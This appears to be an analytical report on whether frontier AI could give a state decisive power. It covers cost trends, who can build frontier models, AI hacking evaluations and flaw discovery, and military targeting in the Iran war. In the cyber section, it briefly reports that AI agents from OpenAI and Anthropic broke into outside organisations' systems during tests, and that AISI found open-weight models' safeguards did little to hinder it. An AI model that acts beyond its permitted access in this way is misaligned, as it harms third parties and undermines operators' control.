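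In August 2026, Zhu published a result on the price per completed task, but withdrew it in November because the data don't show whether that price fell or rose. The token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, so they can't show how a model's token use changed over time. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level of ability in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu's inconclusive result therefore doesn't contradict the other two studies. A customer willing to switch models can probably get last year's quality of work for a small fraction of last year's cost, while the typical customer saves much less.

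### What the newest level costs to use

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute this to the last few points on a test taking far more computation than the earlier ones. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best available result costs ten times more. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

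The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of progress brings a lasting expense, because a company pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. Epoch AI replied that the expense may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls so quickly. Redwood Research tested how much of the progress disappears on a tight budget. It counted only tasks that a model completed for between 1/32 and 1/4 of what a human would cost, and found that the length of those tasks still grew quickly.

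Both trends can continue together for years. Suppose a task costs $1,000 with the best model of 2026, the cost of using the best model triples every year, and any fixed level of ability becomes 13 times cheaper every year:

| Best model of | Cost per task at launch | Cost a year later | Time until a $100 budget covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1,000 | $77 | 11 months |
| 2027 | $3,000 | $231 | 16 months |
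| 2028 | $9,000 | $692 | 21 months |

A user with a fixed budget gets better AI every year but falls further behind the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets. This is a serious risk for small firms and poor countries, but a major power would pay $9,000 for a task that affected its security. Running costs alone won't keep a rival like China from the newest abilities, though China could still lack the model or the chips to run it at scale.

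### Who can build the newest models

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a newcomer needs about 12 times as much money to compete after two years, even though each dollar spent on chips by then buys about 2.2 times as much computing power.

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and computing. Very few companies or governments can spend this much.

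Having the most chips has not put Google clearly ahead, however. It controlled more AI computing power than anyone else, according to an April 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but its best model was still slightly behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

Revenue from selling access to frontier models is also concentrated, mostly in OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd estimated in the spring that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and that Anthropic's had caught up with OpenAI's. He left out Google because its Gemini revenue is hard to separate from its other revenue, so the two companies' exact share is unknown.

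Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 gives firmer figures than the earlier press estimates. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, compared with $1.2 billion a year before, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Of this, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, which is a pace of $46 billion a year. (The filing leaves blank Anthropic's own figure for its annualised revenue.)

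Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that laboratories are unlikely to make large profits from a short-lived advantage when prices are falling so fast. Anthropic's results are some evidence against this. Its second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. It made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters in the filing. Customers seem willing to pay well for the newest models even though last year's models now cost almost nothing, but one profitable quarter doesn't show that they will keep doing so.

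The number of buyers is growing much faster than the number of sellers. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. So far, a few firms produce frontier AI and many customers can use it, although a seller can withdraw access at any time.

Anthropic is also less independent than its revenue suggests. It has signed computing contracts worth about $637 billion with seven companies, several of which, including Google and SpaceXAI, build competing models. A laboratory that tried to dominate everyone else would have to rely partly on its competitors' computers. The US government would be better placed to do this because it has legal authority over the laboratories and most of their suppliers.

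### Is a copied model enough?

A rival that steals or reproduces the leader's model gets copies that are just as capable, but it may be able to run far fewer of them. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run 15 million, and a rival with a tenth of the chips could run 1.5 million. Newer models may need more computing power. Todd guesses from Claude Mythos's price that it is about five times as large as its predecessor. If a model needed five times as much computing power as GPT-5, both numbers would fall to a fifth, and the rival would still have a tenth as many workers as the leader.

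Having ten times as many workers is usually less than ten times as useful. Extra workers help most when the work divides into independent pieces, such as checking thousands of programs for security flaws. If the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, as Cotra's formula for software assumes, a leader with ten times as many researchers as its rival progresses about 3.2 times as fast. Extra workers add almost nothing when each step has to wait for the previous one, as in a series of missile tests. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that such limits could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

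Falling costs help the rival only slowly. It has to get more work out of each chip, and part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't make existing chips more productive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about two years to run as many copies of the stolen model as the leader ran at the start. By then the leader would have a better model and more chips.

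So a copied model would not make the two sides equal, but the rival may only need enough copies to counter whatever the leader tries and keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. A million AI workers might be plenty to repair a country's most important software but far too few to match the leader in every field of weapons research.

Computing power may also become harder to buy. Todd reports that the price of renting chips, which used to fall about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI argued in October that the construction under way could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there was work for all of them. If there is enough work, chips will probably stay scarce, and whoever already owns them will have a larger advantage. Otherwise, the leader's extra copies are worth less.

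### Prices and the two hypotheses

*AI wars*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, predicted that governments would increasingly regulate the most advanced AI while cheaper copies transformed the everyday economy. That could happen whether frontier AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. Someone who expects a superweapon has no reason to expect last year's models to stay expensive, so even a 13-fold yearly fall in their price is only weak evidence for the general-purpose view.

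The prices of abilities that appear once AI does most of the research would be better evidence. The general-purpose view would be more plausible if at least two unconnected companies sold each new ability within a few months of its invention, its price then fell severalfold within a year, and rivals with a tenth of the leader's chips got most of the benefit. The superweapon view would be more plausible if rivals could not buy the newest abilities at any price for a year or more, and the leader kept gaining power roughly in proportion to the number of copies it ran.

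In late 2026, several companies compete to sell frontier models to thousands of large customers, which slightly favours the general-purpose view. High prices alone would not change that, because a rival government could pay them. If a leading company stopped selling its best models despite offers of billions, that would be a much clearer sign that it expected to gain more by keeping them.

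## Cyber operations as a test of decisive state advantage

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. If any ability of today's frontier models could give a state decisive power over its rivals, it is probably this one.

Hacking is also unusually easy to study. The capability is software, so a state with the model and enough chips can use it almost at once. Evaluators can measure it because an attack on a test network either works or fails. Developers can train models on the same signal, which may be why AI became good at hacking before it became good at research. The LessWrong post *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, but did not seem close to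 replacing the company's research scientists. A commenter on the post says that AI has essentially solved finding exploits, but not cybersecurity as a whole.

A cyber advantage would be decisive if it gave a state lasting, large-scale access to an adversary's critical systems, and the adversary could not cut off that access before the state used it for coercion. Critical systems are those a country needs to fight or to function, such as military command networks, power grids and payment systems. Reading a ministry's email for years would not meet this standard, because the spy can't switch anything off. Causing a blackout that engineers repair in two days would also fall short, because the country would face an emergency but would not be defeated.

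### What the tests have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

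Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was twice as good. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer attempts in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in another quarter. A second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never finished, while the May version finished 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that the models got further the more tokens they could use, up to its limit of 100 million per attempt, so a state with a larger budget could probably do better.

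AISI also estimates a time horizon for shorter hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. The research firm Lyptus, working with ten professional security experts, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

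Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI can't tell whether they started a faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a small token budget. The tests therefore give good evidence of fast progress on tasks that take an expert up to about a day, but very little evidence about the months-long operations that states run.

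In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber, the first of its models to reach that level. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves the level for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or one that can devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a goal. If Astra can do either, it is far beyond what AISI's networks test. But a developer has good reason to choose the higher rating when it is unsure, and OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it could not rule the level out. The rating is therefore weaker evidence than a measured success against a defended network would be.

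### What simulated networks leave out

AISI's test networks are small and deliberately vulnerable, and the model starts with access to them. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

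Alarms matter because they limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker locked out for good with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying:

chance of eventual success = s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

With no defenders to lock it out, even a model that succeeds in only 30% of attempts is certain to get in eventually. If half of its failures get it locked out, its chance falls to 46%, and if 90% do, to 32%. Doubling the success rate to 60% raises these figures to 75% and 63%. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates an attacker's chances, greatly when defenders are inattentive but only slightly when they are alert. Defensive tools can also make each attempt less likely to succeed, which would lower these chances.

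Lasting access is harder still, because the attacker has to stay hidden after getting in. If defenders have a 10% chance of discovering an intruder each week, only about 6% of intrusions go undetected for six months. A state holding access to hundreds of critical systems at once would also risk exposing all of its intrusions if one defender discovered an intrusion and warned the others. AISI says it is building networks with active monitoring and real-time responses, and tests on these should provide much better evidence about state operations than tests on the present networks.

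### How soon others get the same ability

The American laboratories were close to one another in cyber capability. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company-network test as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had weeks earlier. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, wrote in a column for the council that Mythos was a glimpse of a world in which the balance between attack and defence tilts dramatically towards whoever can use AI first. He added that a senior US official had told him OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

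Open-weight models take longer to catch up with the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

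If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a similar model that anyone with enough chips could run would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps and matching them may take longer. AISI also gives less weight to its simulated-network result because it has so few such networks.

The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did much worse. The safeguards of the two open-weight models did little to hinder AISI.

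AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to fix flaws before everyone else can find them. Anthropic organised its release of Mythos Preview around this idea. According to TAG24's *Powell and Bessent scramble to meet with top US bank chiefs*, about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, received the model and about $100 million worth of computing through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks, one of the first partners, later tested a cyber version of GPT-5.5 through a similar OpenAI programme.

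A few months of exclusive access therefore went largely to the companies that make or protect the world's software. This weakens the case for a decisive American advantage, because China uses some of the same software and fixes from Microsoft or Google protect Chinese users too.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs that AI had sped up discovery in several fields. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) found a sharp acceleration in software flaws, some in mathematics, and none that was clear in making algorithms more efficient. They counted officially catalogued flaws in several widely used products:

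| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Some of these flaws are serious. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the number of flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after the release of Mythos Preview.

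AI is the most likely cause, but the records don't show how much of the increase it explains. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws in 2026 carry any sign that AI found them. Cunningham and Rush suggest that companies may have spent far more looking for flaws, including by traditional methods, because they feared AI. They used AI agents to collect the data and expect that some mistakes remain.

Cunningham and Rush cite the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 45% more newly catalogued flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited ones. This may mean that defenders were ahead. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so exploitation may still rise. Lists of exploited flaws also include only those that someone has noticed being used, so they would miss any that a state was saving for a war.

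Finding a flaw helps a defender only once the fix is running on the affected machines. An article for the RSA Conference, a large security event, describes two cases from 2026 in which AI-assisted reviewers found exploitable flaws in unfamiliar programs within a week. The maintainers began fixing the flaws within a day, but the fixes took months to reach the products that contained the code. In one case, the code was a free toolkit built into medical imaging systems.

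Large companies have trouble keeping up too. By mid-May, Microsoft had not fixed most of a set of flaws that Mythos had found in its products, ProPublica reports. In July, Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was. Axios warns that organisations may now have only hours to install a fix before attacks begin, instead of days or weeks. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said on a panel in August that the backlog of unfixed flaws was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. His British colleague on the panel blamed years of underinvestment.

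Rushing to fix software flaws can itself cause damage. In November 2026, The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and National Security Agency (NSA) officials had privately told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused a wave of computer failures. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet that summarised the story, airlines cancelled more than 20,000 flights in a week, Microsoft's email and office services failed, customers of several large banks reported problems, and the NSA's top-secret internal network went down. An unnamed congressional source said organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

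This account relies on three unnamed sources, and the public explanations differ from it. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed software errors, Microsoft a technical defect and the NSA scheduled maintenance, while the cause of the air traffic systems failure was still unknown. Some of these explanations are compatible with rushed fixes, since a company could describe a bad fix as a software error and its installation as maintenance. The story is plausible but unproven, and if it is true, defenders can't always speed up repairs by working harder, and an attacker might disrupt a rival just by forcing it to repair everything at once.

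### When a few months' head start would matter

An attacker with a better model can use a flaw until the defender has both discovered and repaired it:

time a flaw stays usable = time until the defender finds it + time to install the fix

If a rival gets a comparable model five months after the leader and then needs three months to install fixes for the flaws it finds, the leader can exploit a flaw for up to eight months. The rival may not know about the flaw for the first five.

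The second part can easily be longer than the first. Suppose the attacker knows 20 separate ways into a network, and the defender finds out about all of them on the same day. If the defender closes 90% of the remaining ones every month, the chance that any are still open falls to one in four in just under two months. At 50% a month it takes about six months, and at 20% about nineteen. The difference between a fast and a slow defender is more than a year, far longer than the lag AISI measured. A country that is months behind in frontier AI but repairs its systems quickly could therefore be safer than the leader. But repairs don't remove an intruder who is already inside, so an attacker who uses the early months to hide in many systems can keep some access after the flaws are fixed.

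Shared software makes a head start harder to exploit. If American agencies find a flaw in a program that both the United States and China use, they can have it fixed, which also protects China, or keep it secret, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it. Secrecy becomes riskier as more countries get capable models. This dilemma does not arise for software that only China uses, such as a domestic control system for its power stations.

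A head start would matter most against software that only the rival uses, running on old equipment that nobody can update. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned of a "patch wave" after the release of Mythos Preview, advises organisations to replace such equipment. Replacing the controls of a power grid, however, takes years. The attacker would also need to be ready to act. Eight months of access to air defences could be extremely valuable to a state that is about to go to war, even if the defenders recovered a week after the first strike. In peacetime the same access mostly yields intelligence and loses its value once the victim notices.

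So cyber operations could plausibly lead to the mixed world, in which AI is weapon-like in one domain. For a superweapon world, the leading state would have to find new ways into its rival's systems faster than the rival closes old ones, year after year, and its access would have to extend to the forces that protect the rival from invasion.

### What states have gained so far

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first hacking campaign known to have run mostly on AI. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), and people stepped in only a handful of times in each attack. Claude also made things up, including passwords.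 The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* quotes the company as saying the hackers succeeded in "a small number of cases". These details come from Anthropic, which also sells AI for cyber defence.

The campaign saved the hackers a lot of labour but brought them no known strategic gain. It also showed that a rival doesn't always have to wait for its own model. The group used an American company's near-frontier product, so China's lag in building models did not protect the targets.

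Other states have adopted AI in similar ways. A witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) in June that a North Korean group had sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse exploits, and had built a larger arsenal than it could have by hand. During tests in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, which shows that frontier models can breach real targets even when nobody intends it.

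The most serious cases came in the autumn. In July a Chinese engineer had published Artex, a free AI tool for testing network security, and hackers soon adapted it. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that he took it down in October, but copies kept circulating. BuzzArena's *Des pirates ont réussi à pirater la CIA* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an espionage campaign that had used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days.

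On 24 November, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies use to analyse public and commercial data. By 4 December, US officials were quite confident that the hackers had links to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Officials and security experts also suspected China-linked hackers of breaching the FBI's national crime database. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) adds the Department of Agriculture to the list but notes that some of the intrusions are still unconfirmed.

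These breaches are embarrassing, but they fall well short of giving the attackers a decisive advantage. Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* reports that the intelligence system held no classified data and that an official said the agencies had lost no critical capability. The hackers may have learned which subjects American analysts were searching for, which would be useful to a spy service. Investigators have not said how much of the hacking AI did.

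Artex users don't seem to need the best models. They mostly connect the tool to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash line, according to an FBI warning reported in Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. In some attacks they went from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours. Nobody has confirmed which model the hackers used against the CIA. If it was one of these, the country with the best AI lost data to hackers with a free tool and a second-rate model, months after its own companies had received early access to better ones. That would be much more surprising if a lead at the frontier gave a country control of cyberspace than if AI mainly helps whoever applies it to badly maintained systems.

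No state is publicly known to have achieved a strategic result by using a frontier model in cyber operations. This is only weak evidence that no state has secretly gained access to a rival's critical systems, because a government that could switch off its rival's power grid would have good reason to hide that ability until a crisis. It is stronger evidence that no state has used such access for coercion, since a state can't extort a rival without the rival noticing. But models as capable as Mythos Preview had existed for only about eight months by early December 2026, and no major powers fought each other in that time, so even a state with a decisive cyber weapon might not yet have had a reason to use it.

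## What frontier models add to military power compared with narrow military AI

Breaking into a network takes little more than a model and some chips. Most other kinds of military force also need weapons, fuel and trained people, so there are more points at which a lead in AI can fail to become an advantage on the battlefield. The best evidence on this comes from the war with Iran. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, American forces used frontier models in combat on a large scale for the first time.

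### What each kind of model does

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that "military AI" covers so many systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They group the systems by use, from guiding a weapon in its last seconds of flight to handling paperwork. A similar division shows where frontier models could help:

| Function | What the AI does | Usual kind of model | What a better model can't supply |
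|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finds vehicles, radars or launchers in images and signals | Small and specialised | A clear view of the target |
| Terminal guidance | Steers a drone onto its target after it loses contact with its pilot | Small, on board the drone | The drone and its warhead |
| Swarming | Coordinates many drones or munitions | Specialised | Enough drones, and links that survive jamming |
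| Intelligence analysis | Combines images, intercepts and reports, and answers questions about them | Specialised models, increasingly with a general one on top | Recent and reliable data |
| Targeting support | Lists and ranks targets and suggests weapons | A mixture | Aircraft and munitions to strike them |
| Planning | Compares courses of action and drafts orders | General | A goal that force can achieve |
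| Logistics | Predicts shortages and plans deliveries | A mixture | Spare parts and factories |
| Software | Writes and repairs code | General | Permission to change the systems that run it |

Many products combine several kinds of model. In Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, vision models track vehicles in satellite images, language models search text for hostile plans, and an analyst can ask about the results in plain English. This description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it.

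### Why a small model can change the cost of a fight

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine is using models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which have roughly a fourteenth of the power of one H200 data-centre chip.

Narrow models are useful because they can run on the weapon itself. Jamming can cut a drone off from both its pilot and a frontier model in a distant data centre just before the drone reaches its target. A small model on board can still track the target and steer the drone the rest of the way.

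The exchange ratio, the value an attacker destroys for each dollar it spends, shows what this is worth:

exchange ratio = hit rate × cost of target / cost of attacking system

The prices and hit rates in this example are invented, not measured in Ukraine. Suppose a $1,000 drone attacks vehicles worth $1 million, hits 20% of the time, and destroys the vehicle with every hit. The exchange ratio, meaning the average value destroyed per dollar spent, is 200. A $200 guidance module that raises the hit rate to 60% would raise the ratio to 500 and reduce the average number of drones needed per vehicle from five to fewer than two.

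Suppose the army instead gives its headquarters a frontier model that finds targets 50% faster. The army can then destroy 50% more vehicles if it has enough drones, but each dollar still destroys only $200 worth of equipment. To match the module, the frontier model would have to find targets worth 2.5 times as much. It might sometimes find such targets, since an air-defence radar can matter far more than other equipment of the same price, but probably not for every drone the army launches.

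The module improves the ratio whenever it raises the hit rate by a larger percentage than it raises the cost. In this example, it breaks even if the hit rate rises from 20% to 24%. A missile that already hits 90% of the time has much less room to improve. Small models therefore change costs most for cheap, inaccurate weapons that an army uses in large numbers.

The advantage can shrink quickly because opponents adapt. If nets stop three out of four drones of either type, the ratio falls to 125 with the module and 50 without it.

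Cheap guidance doesn't depend on having the best frontier model, so it could transform a war without supporting the superweapon hypothesis. For this reason, Gupta and Reddie argue that controls on computing power miss many dangerous systems. Their other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

### The Pentagon's desk work

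The US Department of Defense's most widely used programme for frontier models, GenAI.mil, is mainly for office work. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a commentary hostile to the programme. Grok and ChatGPT were added at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that September figure to a senior defence official. It would be about two thirds of the intended users within ten months of the launch, which is very fast for an armed force, although some of them may have asked only a question or two.

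The reported benefits are savings in staff time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for security at the football World Cup, cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These figures come from the head of the team that built the tools, and they don't measure performance in combat.

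Saving staff time often does little to speed up an army. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to a Defense Logistics Agency official cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. If an agent cut 85 hours of paperwork from a three-year wait, the part would arrive about 0.3% sooner. The agency hopes to gain more by predicting shortages early enough to order parts in advance, but it first has to clean up and standardise its data.

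### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation, but CNA's *US military's reported use of Claude raises questions about AI in warfare* says it is unclear exactly how the military uses the model. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, guessed that Claude had searched maps or followed Venezuelan media in real time, according to *UI v smrtonosni vlogi*, an article by the Slovenian news site 24ur. None of these accounts measures how much Claude helped.

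Much more is public about the Iran war, in which the US military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that Palantir's software also recommended weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and assessed whether a strike would be legal.

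American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI could cut targeting work from hours or days to seconds, according to CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*.

It is unclear how much of this speed came from a frontier model, or which model was responsible. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, swore in court that Maven's frontier-model tools had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he credited a government version of Grok. But CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* had reported in March that Claude was the only large AI model operating on the department's classified systems. Stanley was also defending Grok's developer in a lawsuit that threatened its data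 centre's power supply, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* notes that he identified none of the targets.

The strike counts suggest that finding targets soon stopped being the main limit on strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month. Together with the earlier counts, this implies about 1,000 strikes on the first day, 330 a day over the next three and 420 a day for the rest of the month. The sources may count targets differently, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day. If so, it had more candidates than it struck, perhaps because it lacked aircraft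 or munitions, or because many of the targets weren't worth hitting.

People also have to check the machine's suggestions. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 suggestions a day keep 21 people busy for an eight-hour shift. Shorter checks make errors easier to miss. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school and killed more than 150 people, according to Common Dreams. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the strikes but argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation.

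### Speed without victory

None of this won the war. By April, the campaign had killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior officials and destroyed 80% of its air defences. Park wrote in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*"6주 지났는데 끝이 안 보인다"…이란 전쟁, AI도 못 끝낸 전쟁*) that Iran kept fighting because it had given local units authority to fire on their own. In July, Shuker and Milburn judged in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

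The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the world that strategy requires, cope badly with new situations and flatter their users. However, he relies partly on a remark he overheard from a diplomat, and he only presumes that the United States used AI for strategy. One reader replied that DeepSeek had put the odds of successful regime change at practically zero just before the war. If that is true, a frontier model gave better advice than the government followed, but one correct answer does not prove strategic skill.

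According to CNA's commentary on the war with Iran, short-range missiles, especially those on mobile launchers, could survive even constant surveillance. This is the war's most relevant lesson for the superweapon hypothesis because Aschenbrenner's argument about nuclear forces depends on the attacker finding nearly all such launchers at once. American forces had not done this against Iran, a much weaker opponent, by the time of the commentary.

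### NATO, China and Iran's own use of Claude

In November 2026, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that OpenAI was giving NATO's core institutions access to advanced models for cyber defence, to find and fix flaws. It reported that the institutions had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 full-length attempts at AISI's simulated company network. NATO is therefore doing more than a small trial, but the number of tokens doesn't show how many flaws it fixed or how many attacks it stopped.

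Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes the head of NATO's communications agency as calling such models a "generational leap". He also said the agency would use what it learned about costs to compare competing products, so NATO may not stay with OpenAI. In the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants used OpenAI's tools to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. The exercise was useful training, but it did not provide evidence from a real conflict.

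The evidence on China is mostly about access to AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that Chinese AI companies already worked closely with the People's Liberation Army. It also said that American defence agencies could hardly use the most powerful models for many important tasks because they lacked computing power and bought technology too slowly. The Pentagon has since adopted frontier models quickly, so the comparison is out of date on the American side. The Chinese-origin destroyer dataset and the use of Claude by state-sponsored hackers in 2025 show Chinese interest in both narrow and frontier AI, but neither shows what a frontier model has added to a Chinese military operation.

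Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked adversary had also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The attempt suggests that it is hard to keep both sides in a war from using the same commercial model, though it doesn't prove that Claude helped.

### Will general models absorb the narrow ones?

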